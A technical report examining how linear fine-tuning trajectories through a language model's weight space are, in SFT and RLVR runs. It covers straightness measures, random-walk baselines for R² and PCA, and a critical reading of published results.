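# How linear is the path that fine-tuning takes through weight space

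## What a fine-tuning path is, and four ways it could be linear

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been pretrained, which means trained at length on a large, general body of data. Pretraining gives a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, a broad command of language. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower purpose, such as acting as a chat assistant or solving mathematics problems. It keeps the architecture the same and changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A modern language model has billions of weights.

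Those numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point. A network with two weights is a point on a plane, and one with seven billion is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, where distances and angles follow the same formulas. Training moves the point in small discrete steps, so a fine-tuning run is a sequence of points from the starting weights to the final ones. Researchers have called such a path linear in at least four different senses, and a run can be linear in one sense but not in the others.

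### How training moves the weights

Each step starts from a batch of training data. The loss measures how badly the network does on that batch, and the gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The optimizer, the program that updates the weights, moves them against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, averages recent gradients and rescales each weight's entry by its recent size. The result is the optimizer's direction, which AdamW multiplies by the learning rate. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly toward zero. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) rearranges this rule to calculate the optimizer's direction from the weights. If W(t) and W(t+1) are the weights at two consecutive steps, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of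 the shrinkage, the direction was exactly −(W(t+1) − W(t))/η − λW(t).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network on example responses. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to it, given everything before it. The average loss over a response falls as the network assigns more probability to the example's tokens. Each token provides its own training signal, and the examples stay the same as the network changes.

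Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*, uses no example responses. The network generates its own answers to a prompt, an automatic check passes or fails each one (for example, by comparing a number with the known result or running code against tests), and training makes the passing answers more probable. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each a score, called its advantage. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers pass, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58.

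Every token in an answer receives that same number. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this makes the signal noisy, because a correct line of algebra loses probability along with the later mistake that made the answer wrong. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all the answers to a prompt pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training runs can still be long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

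Learning rates differ a great deal between SFT and RLVR. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained the small open model OLMo 2 1B in successive stages. In SFT, the rate rose briefly to 3×10⁻⁵ and then fell linearly to zero. In RLVR, it stayed at 5×10⁻⁷, one-sixtieth of the SFT peak.

One copy of a seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so trainers rarely save the weights at every step. Instead, they periodically save a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights at one training step. The OLMo 2 runs saved one every 1,000 updates during SFT and every 200 steps during RLVR. The displacement at a checkpoint is the vector of weight changes since the start of the run. The chord is the straight line in weight space between two checkpoints, usually the first and the last. Its points are (1 − α)θ(0) + αθ(T), where θ(0) and θ(T) are the weights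 at the two ends and α runs from 0 to 1. Anyone who has both ends can compute these points in minutes without any training.

People outside the lab that trained a model rarely get more than its weights before and after fine-tuning. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of models together with the intermediate checkpoints from every stage. They note that Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model, was released without its base version. Outsiders therefore have only one point on its path and can't draw a chord. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses 13 intermediate checkpoints from the RLVR stage of Olmo 3's 7B Think model, between steps 50 and 1,375. The early ones are mostly 25 steps apart and the last two are 325 apart, so the speed of the run has to be measured per step, not per checkpoint. What happened between checkpoints has to be inferred.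 *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* does this with a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the saved points, rather than straight segments.

### Four claims about one path

Write θ(t) for the weights at step t. The four claims are these.

- Shape: the checkpoints lie near one line. In symbols, θ(t) ≈ θ(0) + s(t)·v, where v is one fixed direction and the number s(t) gives the run's position along it.
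- Pace: the run advances along that line by equal amounts per step, so that s(t) = k·t for some constant k. Where the path is not straight, one can still ask this about its progress in the direction of the chord.
- Loss: performance changes smoothly along the chord, with no ridge of bad models between the ends. This concerns models that the run may never have visited.
- Response: outputs change in proportion to the weights. Going twice as far in some direction changes the output, for instance the log-probability of a token, twice as much.

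A single measurement often tests several of these claims at once. Wang and colleagues fit a straight line to each weight as a function of the step number, which tests shape and pace together. They also fit one to the log-probability of each token, which tests response as well. A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a random walk, a path whose steps are independent of one another, can fit well. Toy networks with two weights are enough to show that one claim can hold when another fails.

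A point that visits (0, 0), (3, 0), (1, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0) in that order is always on the horizontal axis, so the shape claim holds exactly, but the pace claim fails badly. Real runs have a milder version of this problem. If a run always heads in the same direction, and its steps are proportional to a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, it covers three quarters of its total distance in the first half of its steps. The schedule alone makes the pace uneven, even though the path is straight. Conversely, a point that moves steadily to the right while weaving up and down keeps an even pace on a crooked path.

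The loss claim can be true when the path is curved, so a harmless chord is no evidence of a straight path. For example, a run could follow a half circle from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) across the flat floor of a basin, where every model does equally well on average. (The run can keep moving there because individual batches still have gradients.) Every model on the chord would be as good as the ends, but halfway through, the run would be one unit away from the chord, which is only two units long. A straight row of checkpoints also doesn't guarantee a harmless chord, because a run with long steps can jump over a narrow ridge and leave good checkpoints on either side.

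The response claim can fail even when the path is perfect. Let the network's output be the product of its two weights, a crude model of two layers in sequence. Start at (1, 1) and add 1 to each weight at every step. The weights move along a line at constant speed, through (2, 2) and (3, 3) to (4, 4), while the output goes 1, 4, 9, 16. Wang and colleagues derive the same effect for a layer inside a real language model. Such a layer multiplies its weights W by an input x, and x shifts during training too, because the earlier layers are changing. If both move linearly, the output is

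(W₀ + ΔW·t)(x₀ + Δx·t) = W₀x₀ + (ΔW·x₀ + W₀·Δx)t + ΔW·Δx·t²,

which is quadratic in t. In the layer they examined, the last term turned out to be very small, so how badly proportionality fails is a question of size that only measurement can settle.

Looking only at the toy product's output can also hide both an uneven pace and a non-proportional response. Suppose both weights follow √(1 + 3t) instead. They slow down as t increases, so the pace is uneven, and the output is still a product, so the response is not proportional. These two effects cancel, making the output 1 + 3t, which rises by exactly 3 per unit of t.

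### What depends on each claim

Several techniques treat weight space as if it were linear, and they don't all need the same kind of linearity.

Averaging checkpoints depends on the loss claim. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), a method for the late part of pretraining, averages checkpoints within each of several training branches, then mixes the averages of two branches in varying proportions and keeps the mixture that does best on validation data. None of this requires a straight path. The average of all the points on the half circle above is at about (0, 0.64), which the run never visited, but if the loss is flat across that region, averaging doesn't raise it. Averaging can raise the loss when there is a loss barrier, which *AlphaWiSE* (2026) defines as the largest amount by which the loss on the segment between two models exceeds the linear interpolation of the losses at its ends.

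Other methods add one model's weight changes to another model, or subtract them to remove a behaviour. These methods depend on the response claim because they assume that the combined effect of two weight changes is the sum of their separate effects. This assumption fails in the product network, where raising either weight by 1 from (1, 1) adds 1 to the output, but raising both adds 3. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested a related assumption, that each task has a fixed set of useful directions in weight space. In a small synthetic transformer and in low-rank adapters (compact trainable add-ons) for GPT-2, those directions drifted substantially within 100 training steps, which suggests that any linearity holds only locally.

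Such arithmetic can still work in practice. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) transfers the post-training changes of an ordinary left-to-right language model into a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining many positions together. The merged model kept most of the successes of both models. The two models' own weight changes were nearly at right angles, but they shifted the diffusion model's internal representations in much more similar ways. This suggests that the direction of a weight change is an imperfect guide to its effect.

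Pace matters when predicting weights to skip training steps. To predict the weights at a future step t′ from checkpoints at t₀ and t₁, Wang and colleagues extend the line between them: W(t′) = W(t₀) + β(W(t₁) − W(t₀)), with β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀). This assumes that the weights keep moving in the same direction and at the same average pace. In the straight run with the falling learning rate, the weights have covered 0.75 of their total distance by the halfway step. The formula doubles that to 1.5, so the prediction overshoots the true end by half the length of the run, even though the direction is exactly right. The direction can also be wrong. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fitted one direction per weight matrix to the first 75 steps of an RLVR run and extended it, and the predicted weights drifted from the real ones in both direction and magnitude.

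The shape claim matters most to people who want checkpoints that nobody released. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to infer a model's training data from only the base and fine-tuned versions. Because gradients may change direction during training, they create "synthetic checkpoints" on the chord and look for texts whose gradients align, on average, with the remaining direction to the final model. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use 15 evenly spaced points on the chord to estimate what proportion of a fine-tuning set came from each source.

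Huang and colleagues also ran the comparison with real checkpoints in place of the invented ones, and the invented ones did better. With a trained readout on the language model BERT, the mean error in the estimated proportions was about 0.05 for points on the chord and between 0.07 and 0.08 for the real path. They attribute the gap to noise in the real path, from random batches and changes in the learning rate. That is a good reason to use the chord as a tool, but the gap is, if anything, evidence against the claims of shape and pace for those particular runs. If the runs had been straight and evenly paced, the two sets of points would have been nearly the same models, with nearly equal errors.

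## How straightness is measured, and what a random walk would score

Researchers have used at least five measures to test claims about the shape and pace of a run. Some of these are high even for a random walk. For example, pure noise can put about 80% of a run's movement in a single direction, so that figure isn't enough to show that a path is nearly straight. Each measure therefore needs a baseline, which is its value on a random walk without drift, meaning that the steps have no tendency to keep pointing the same way.

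### Five measures

Below, u(i) = θ(i) − θ(i−1) is the update between two consecutive points, d(t) = θ(t) − θ(0) is the displacement at step t, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

The simplest measure divides the distance from start to finish by the distance travelled:

‖d(T)‖ / (‖u(1)‖ + ‖u(2)‖ + … + ‖u(T)‖).

The ratio of net displacement to distance travelled is 1 for a run that never turns, whatever its speed, and 0 for a run that ends where it began. Backtracking lowers the ratio even when all the points are on one line. The point that moved back and forth along the horizontal axis in the previous section travelled 10 units and ended 2 units from its start, so its ratio is 0.2. A low ratio doesn't prove that the steps were random. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network with 83 weights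 on the full dataset at every step, so nothing was random after the starting weights were chosen. They still found hints of chaotic motion at some learning rates.

The cosine between two updates compares their directions:

cos(u(i), u(j)) = u(i)·u(j) / (‖u(i)‖ ‖u(j)‖).

The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In a space of seven billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 in size, so even 0.01 is a clear sign of a shared direction. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, also apply the formula to the displacements at every pair of checkpoints, and to the raw weights. Raw weights are a poor choice for fine-tuning because they change so little that any two checkpoints have a cosine near 1, however crooked the route between them.

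A third measure is how fast the displacement grows. Under steady drift, ‖d(t)‖ is proportional to t. In a random walk it is proportional to √t, because independent steps are nearly at right angles and so, by Pythagoras, their squared lengths add. Doubling the number of steps doubles the displacement in the first case and multiplies it by 1.41 in the second. (Evolution strategies, which fine-tune a model by averaging random perturbations according to their rewards, follow the square-root law closely, as Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found.)

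The fourth measure scores the lines that Wang and colleagues fit to individual weights. If w(t) is a weight's value at step t and ŵ(t) = a + bt is its line, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ(w(t) − ŵ(t))² / Σ(w(t) − w̄)²,

where w̄ is the weight's average over the run. This is the share of the weight's variation that the line explains.

The fifth measure uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to break a matrix into independent patterns, ordered by size. The displacements d(1), …, d(T) form the rows of a matrix M, and the SVD writes M = UΣVᵀ. The first column of V, v₁, is the direction along which the run has the largest total squared displacement. Its share of the total over all directions is σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. The coefficient c₁(t) = d(t)·v₁ is the run's position along v₁ at step t. A share near 1 supports the claim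 about shape, and a straight graph of c₁(t) supports the claim about pace.

Principal component analysis (PCA) usually does the same calculation after centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row. It then measures movement around the run's average position instead of away from its start. Papers differ on whether to centre, and the random-walk baseline depends on that choice.

### A worked example

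In a hypothetical run of 500 steps, each step has length 1, with a component of 0.1 along one fixed direction and the rest in a new random direction in a space of billions of dimensions. The random parts of any two steps are almost exactly at right angles, so the cosine between the steps is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The run therefore looks directionless if we compare only individual steps.

After n steps, the drift adds up to 0.1n, while the random parts have a combined length of √(0.99n). At n = 500 these are 50 and 22.2, which gives a displacement of √(50² + 22.2²) = 54.7. Displacement over path length is 54.7/500, or 0.11, and the cosine between the total displacement and the fixed direction is 50/54.7 = 0.91. The path is very crooked from step to step, but it ends up roughly where the drift alone would have taken it.

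Cutting the run into blocks gives results in between. A block of 100 steps has a drift of 10 and a random part of 9.95, so the cosine between two such blocks is 100/199, or about 0.5. For blocks of m steps, the cosine is 0.01m/(0.01m + 0.99), which is 0.09 for blocks of 10 and 0.72 for blocks of 250. Whether a run looks straight can therefore depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, displacement over path length is 0.78 instead of 0.11, because the saved points skip most of the zigzags. The ratio also rises for a driftless walk, from 0.045 over 500 single steps to 0.45 over five blocks.

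Drift outweighs noise only after step 99 of this run. The displacement grows by a factor of 1.45 from step 5 to step 10, almost as in a random walk, and by a factor of 1.85 from step 250 to step 500. Wang and colleagues report that individual gradients in RLVR have a correlation below 0.03 with the dominant direction of the updates. With a component of 0.03 instead of the 0.1 in this example, drift would take about 1,100 steps to match the noise.

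### A line fitted to a random walk

Economists encountered the problem with R² decades ago because many economic series resemble random walks. In *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) fitted straight lines to random walks with no trend and got an R² of around 0.44. The length of the series made no difference, because a random walk looks statistically the same at every scale. Its largest movements are also its slowest, and a slow movement resembles a trend over any window. Nelson and Kang also found that the usual significance tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend, and that a standard correction for correlation between successive errors removes only part of the bias. A tiny p-value on a weight's slope is therefore weak evidence of drift.

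Individual random walks vary widely around the 0.44 average, and about a quarter exceed 0.7, the threshold Wang and colleagues use for strong linearity. One weight above 0.7 is therefore weak evidence against a random walk. But Wang and colleagues report that most weights exceed 0.7 in RLVR, which makes those runs straighter than a plain driftless walk.

R² also depends on how the weights are combined. Instead of averaging each weight's R², one can add up the explained variation over all weights and divide by the total variation. A driftless walk then has an R² of 0.60, because the weights that vary most count most, and a line usually fits those best.

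### The principal components of a random walk

PCA can also make a random walk in a high-dimensional space seem to occupy only a few dimensions, even though the walk almost never repeats a direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed long driftless walks in spaces with many more dimensions than steps. After centring, the k-th component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second, and about 95% for the first 12 together. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these figures.

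Displacements measured from the start of a run share steps. The displacement at step 500 contains all 400 steps of the displacement at step 400, plus 100 more. Singh and colleagues show that, in a random walk with equal-sized steps, the displacements at steps s and t have a cosine of √(s/t), where s is the earlier step. The displacement halfway through such a walk therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with the final one, even though the steps in the second half are independent of those in the first.

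Much of the fine-tuning literature doesn't centre, which makes the baseline higher. The derivation for this case is this report's own, as are the other baselines here without a cited source. If each step has an expected squared length of 1, the dot product d(s)·d(t) is close to min(s, t), the number of steps the two displacements share. This product is the entry of MMᵀ in row s and column t. The eigenvalues of MMᵀ are the squared singular values of M, and its eigenvectors give the shape of each coefficient over time.

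For a long run, t can be treated as continuous from 0 to T. The task is then to find functions f and numbers λ such that

∫₀ᵀ min(s, t) f(s) ds = λ f(t).

Differentiating twice with respect to t gives −f(t) = λ f″(t), with f(0) = 0 at the start and f′(T) = 0 at the end. The solutions are

f_k(t) = sin((2k − 1)πt/2T), with λ_k = 4T²/((2k − 1)²π²).

The eigenvalues add up to ∫₀ᵀ t dt = T²/2, so the k-th component holds 8/((2k − 1)²π²) of the total. The first holds 8/π², or 81%, and the next four hold 9.0%, 3.2%, 1.7% and 1.0%. Some papers report the first component's share of the top five rather than of the total, which is 84.5% for a driftless walk.

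The first coefficient follows sin(πt/2T), a quarter of a sine wave, which rises throughout the run and flattens towards the end. A straight line fits it with an R² of 0.96. With centring, the coefficient is half a cosine wave, and the R² is 0.99. Noise alone can therefore produce a path that appears to have one dominant direction and to advance along it at a nearly constant pace.

The table compares the driftless walk with the worked example, which has real drift. Both have 500 steps.

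| Measure | Straight, evenly paced run | Worked example | Driftless walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement over path length, single steps | 1 | 0.11 | 0.045 |
| Cosine between the first and last 250 steps | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Growth in displacement, step 250 to step 500 | ×2 | ×1.85 | ×1.41 |
| R² against step number, all weights pooled | 1 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Share of the first component, uncentred | 100% | 95% | 81% |
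| R² of a line through the first coefficient | 1 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

The cosine between the two halves of the run is the best measure for distinguishing drift from noise, because the halves share no steps, and the R² of the first coefficient is the worst.

Given these baselines, two figures from *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* are not strong evidence of drift. In one weight matrix of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the first component held 81.4% of the variance in the top five components, slightly less than the 84.5% for a driftless walk. For most matrices, a line fitted the first coefficient with an R² above 0.98, slightly more than the walk's 0.96.

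Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained a language model with 51 million weights from scratch. The first uncentred component held 78–81% of the squared displacement in every block of the network. Xu called the path "overwhelmingly one-dimensional", but a driftless random walk would give 81%. Xu also found that updates over 200 steps had cosines of roughly 0.15 to 0.32 with this main direction early in training, about 20 to 30 times the level for random directions. Some alignment was inevitable, because Xu computed the main direction from those same updates. In a driftless walk of 50 equal blocks of steps, as many as Xu had, the first block would have a cosine of 0.2 with the first component.

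Another of Xu's measurements holds up better because it compares separate stretches of training. The main direction of the first 4,000 steps and that of the remaining 6,000 had a cosine of 0.32 in absolute value. Independent steps would give almost zero, so the two stretches were related. But their main directions were about 71° apart, so the path was far from straight, and the absolute value doesn't show whether the later movement continued the earlier one or partly undid it.

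A second study, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), did compare its result with a random walk. It examined small transformers that first memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. After centring, the first component held 68–83% of the variance of the attention weights, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random walk. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the effect isn't necessarily large. The lowest figure, 68%, is only a little above the 61% that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula gives for a random walk.

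Pictures of the path can mislead in the same way. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) criticizes plots that use the direction from start to finish as one axis and a random direction as the other. Any path looks straight in such a plot because it moves almost not at all along the random direction. Plots of the first two principal components can also mislead, though more subtly, because a driftless random walk traces a smooth parabola in that plane. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the angle by which a run turns at each checkpoint in such a plane, and reports small turns through most of one of its two runs. A driftless walk with the same 17 turning points, plotted on its own components, would turn by only about 7° at each, even though its successive displacements are at right angles in the full weight space.

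### What shifts the baselines

Real optimizers don't take independent steps of equal size, so the plain walk is only a first approximation.

Momentum, the averaging of recent gradients, makes neighbouring updates similar even when the gradients are pure noise. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's model, each update is γ times the previous one plus fresh noise, so consecutive updates have a cosine similarity of γ, which is commonly 0.9. With that value, 500 steps without drift give a ratio of displacement to path length of about 0.19, higher than the 0.11 in the worked example, which does have drift. The similarity between updates fades within a few dozen steps, so momentum matters much less for widely spaced checkpoints. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that momentum concentrates the variance of a short walk in fewer components but makes no difference in the limit of a long walk.

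In practice, momentum can also accompany a less straight path. Singh and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 and measured the angles between its net weight updates from successive passes through the data. Soon after the start of training, these angles exceeded 90°, so each pass partly undid the one before. The angles were larger with momentum than without it, and larger still when the optimizer also shrank the weights towards zero.

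A learning-rate schedule that starts high and decays makes a random walk look straighter, because the large early steps dominate every later displacement. Singh and colleagues give the cosine between the displacements of a driftless walk at steps s and t as √(H(s)/H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the squared learning rates up to step t. If the rate falls linearly to zero, as it often does in supervised fine-tuning, the displacement at the halfway point has a cosine of 0.94 with the final one, compared with 0.71 at a constant rate. The uncentred share of the first component is 89%, compared with 81% at a constant rate. A supervised run can therefore look straighter than a reinforcement learning run with a constant rate only because of its schedule.

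With few checkpoints, a random walk scores higher on some measures of straightness and about the same on others. A line through two points always fits perfectly, and a line through three equally spaced points from a driftless walk has an average R² of 0.63. The first principal component's share of variance hardly changes, and is 82% with five displacements. The ratio of displacement to path length is the most sensitive to the number of checkpoints. It is 1/√N for a driftless walk divided into N equal segments, so two published ratios aren't comparable unless N is the same.

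Noise also differs from weight to weight. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that their result still holds in this case, provided the noise spreads over many more directions than there are steps. If most of the noise is confined to a few directions, the first component may just be the noisiest direction. Rescaling a weight doesn't change its own R², but weights that respond to the same noise rise and fall together, so a billion high R² values provide far fewer than a billion independent pieces of evidence.

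Rounding matters most at the small learning rates of RLVR. Many models are stored in a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of that size must move about 60 full steps in the same direction before its saved value changes. Wang and colleagues reasonably exclude weights that stay constant throughout, because R² is undefined for them. But the remaining weights all moved far enough to register, and lines tend to fit such weights better even when they moved at random. Rounding also turns small movements into jumps. A weight that jumps once has an R² of 0.75 if it jumps halfway through the run. If the jump is equally likely to happen at any moment, the average R² is 0.5, which is still above the 0.44 of an unrounded random walk.

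A walk can also be less straight than the baseline if something pulls it back. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied walks in a bowl-shaped loss, where each step combines random noise with a pull towards the minimum, which strengthens with distance. The walk spreads freely at first. Once the pull and the noise balance, it stays at a roughly constant distance from the minimum, and its variance spreads over many more components.

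Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found signs of such confinement in the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. The learning rate η was constant, and AdamW-type optimizers move each weight by about η per step, so D independent steps should move it by about η√D. Wilam measured three weight matrices in one layer. Over 1,000 steps, they moved 0.51–0.67 of that distance. Over 20,000–30,000 steps, they moved 0.65 of it early in training but only 0.30 late, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out. The absolute figures depend on the assumed step size, so the fall from 0.65 to 0.30 is more reliable. A free random walk would have overestimated how far this layer moved, and a straight line would have done so by far more.

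Because so many things shift the baselines, the best comparison is a simulated walk with the same features as the run. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) builds one from the path's own steps, keeping their lengths but shuffling their order and giving each a new random direction. The paths in that study come from compressing text into a few vectors rather than from training a model's weights. In the smaller models, the real paths needed 82–89% as many components as the simulated walks to capture 99% of the variance, so a random walk accounts for most of their apparent simplicity. The same method works for fine-tuning checkpoints, but the simulated steps should stay in their original order, because shuffling them destroys the effect of a learning-rate schedule.

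### Why prediction is a harder test

All these difficulties arise because the line, or the main direction, is computed from the same checkpoints it is then used to describe. Using it to predict later checkpoints avoids this, because the past steps of a driftless random walk give no information about its next steps, however well a line fits the past ones.

Extending the line between two checkpoints, as in the previous section's formula, helps distinguish a straight path from a random walk. For example, the line through steps 0 and 250 can be used to predict the weights at step 500, and its error compared with that of a baseline that assumes the weights stay where they were at step 250. For a driftless random walk, such as the one that scored 0.96 on a fitted line, the extended line has twice the squared error of the baseline, because it repeats the noise from the first half and also misses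 the noise from the second. For a straight, evenly paced run, it removes all of the baseline's error. In the worked example, the line's prediction is off by 22.2 units and the baseline's by 29.5, so the line removes 43% of the squared error.

This test has to compare the predicted weights with the trained weights. Many studies instead measure how well the predicted model performs on a benchmark. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* predicted step 500 of a 1.5-billion-weight model from its first 75 steps. The predicted model solved 71.6% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, and the trained model solved 71.5%. Extending the early direction was clearly useful, but two models with different weights can have the same score, so the match doesn't show that training followed a straight line.

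## How straight reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning runs are

In RLVR runs, most weights follow a straight line more closely than they would in a driftless random walk. This is good evidence that they move in a persistent direction, although a smoothly curving path could give the same result. Tests on later checkpoints support a straight line much less strongly, and in one study the figures almost exactly match those of a driftless walk. The evidence on SFT is weaker because the main comparison uses a single run with a very high learning rate.

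### Lines fitted to individual weights

The largest set of measurements comes from Wang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in January 2026 as *Not All Steps Are Informative*. They fitted a line to each weight as a function of the step number in 13 settings, 12 with RLVR and one with SFT. Some of the RLVR checkpoints came from runs that other groups had released. Besides GRPO, the runs used two related algorithms: REINFORCE++, which standardizes advantages over the whole batch, and GSPO, which uses the probability of the whole answer instead of each token's. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ unless the table gives another.

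| Model | Training | Weights, median R² | Weights above 0.7 | Tokens, median R² | Tokens above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 0.845 | 79.4% | 0.831 | 72.0% |
| Same | GRPO, rate 3×10⁻⁶ | 0.812 | 73.9% | 0.832 | 70.1% |
| Same | GRPO, rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.835 | 76.2% | 0.783 | 66.0% |
| Same | REINFORCE++ | 0.732 | 70.7% | 0.758 | 62.1% |
| Same | GSPO | 0.752 | 71.7% | 0.802 | 69.1% |
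| Same | GRPO, plain SGD optimizer | 0.810 | 73.4% | 0.768 | 63.1% |
| Open-Nemotron-1.5B | GRPO | 0.757 | 72.5% | 0.732 | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 0.862 | 81.6% | 0.835 | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GRPO | 0.774 | 74.2% | 0.743 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 0.868 | 82.4% | 0.829 | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO, instruction following | 0.811 | 77.7% | 0.826 | 70.5% |
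| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 0.750 | 70.2% | 0.781 | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT, rate 10⁻³ | 0.426 | 25.9% | 0.344 | 21.0% |
| Driftless random walk | | about 0.44 | about 25% | about 0.44 | about 25% |

All twelve RLVR runs scored far above the driftless baseline. Model size made no clear difference. Switching from GRPO to REINFORCE++ lowered the median more than a tenfold increase in the learning rate did, but each row is a single run, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Momentum doesn't explain the high scores, because the run with plain SGD had no momentum and still reached 0.810.

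These percentages leave out the constant weights, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes only about 20% of a model's weights. If that holds here, "over 70% of weights" means over 70% of the fifth that changed. Rounding can't explain the high scores of the changed weights, because a weight that jumps only once has an R² of at most 0.75. For the median to exceed 0.8, most of the changed weights must move repeatedly in the same direction. Lines fitted the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals between layers, poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because these weights settle early in training.

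If each weight combines steady drift with independent noise, in the same proportion for all weights, a median R² of 0.845 means that the accumulated drift is about twice the accumulated noise by the end of the run. For the twelve RLVR runs, this ratio would range from about 1.4 to 2.1. At these ratios, the movement in the second half of a run would be at an angle of about 45° to 60° to the movement in the first half. The path would therefore not be straight, though its two halves would share a strong direction for a space of billions of dimensions.

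A noiseless path that bends could also produce the same scores. If a run traveled at constant speed along a half circle, and each weight depended on the two coordinates of that plane in random proportions, the median R² would be 0.83 and 62% of the weights would exceed 0.7. Yet the run would finish heading in the opposite direction from its start, and its two halves would be at right angles. A line fits most of the weights well because a slow bend, like a slow trend, changes each weight gradually.

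The R² values are therefore strong evidence against independent steps, and they show that whatever moves the weights persists for a large part of the run. They are weak evidence about the path's shape, because the direction of movement could still change along the way.

### The supervised run

The SFT run is almost indistinguishable from a driftless walk on this measure. Its median is 0.426, and 25.9% of its weights are above 0.7. For the walk, the median is 0.44 and the share is about a quarter. The match in both figures matters because a low median alone could have another cause.

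An uneven pace lowers R² even on a straight path. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a straight run scores 0.94 on every weight, so an ordinary schedule lowers R² only slightly. But a straight run that covers 63% of its distance in the first tenth of the steps and then slows exponentially scores only 0.48. Supervised training on a small dataset could plausibly follow this pattern. In such a run, though, every weight would have the same score and none would exceed 0.7, so a fast start can't fully explain the measured scores.

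A run with a low R² can still have learned something. Drift can improve the model a great deal while contributing little to the total movement, because the noise spreads over so many directions that don't affect the output.

This comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the runs differed in learning rate, model and training data. The SFT run used a learning rate of 10⁻³, which is 1,000 times the rate of most of the RLVR runs and 33 times the SFT peak in the OLMo 2 runs described earlier. At that rate, noise and overshooting could easily hide a drift that would be visible at 10⁻⁵. Wang and colleagues say the SFT run used the same base model as the main RLVR run, but their detailed results list Qwen2.5-1.5B for SFT and a DeepSeek distillation for RLVR. The SFT run was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while RLVR used the harder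 DeepScaleR set. A fair test would train one model on one set of problems with both methods, using learning rates that move the weights about equally far.

### Token probabilities

Wang and colleagues applied the same analysis to the model's outputs. They had the starting model write 64 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At every checkpoint, they calculated the log-probability of each token in these same texts, given everything before it. Then they fitted a line to each token's log-probability against the step number. Fixing the texts is a good choice because it separates changes in the probability the model assigns to a given text from changes in what it writes. It also limits the test to phrases that the starting model produced.

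In the main run, the median R² was 0.831 for token log-probabilities and 0.845 for weights. If the weights followed a driftless walk and the outputs responded proportionally, the log-probabilities would also follow driftless walks, with an average R² of 0.44. The token results therefore support drift too. They also make a strongly disproportionate response unlikely over the range that training covered, although a gentle curve would still give a high R², as it does for weights.

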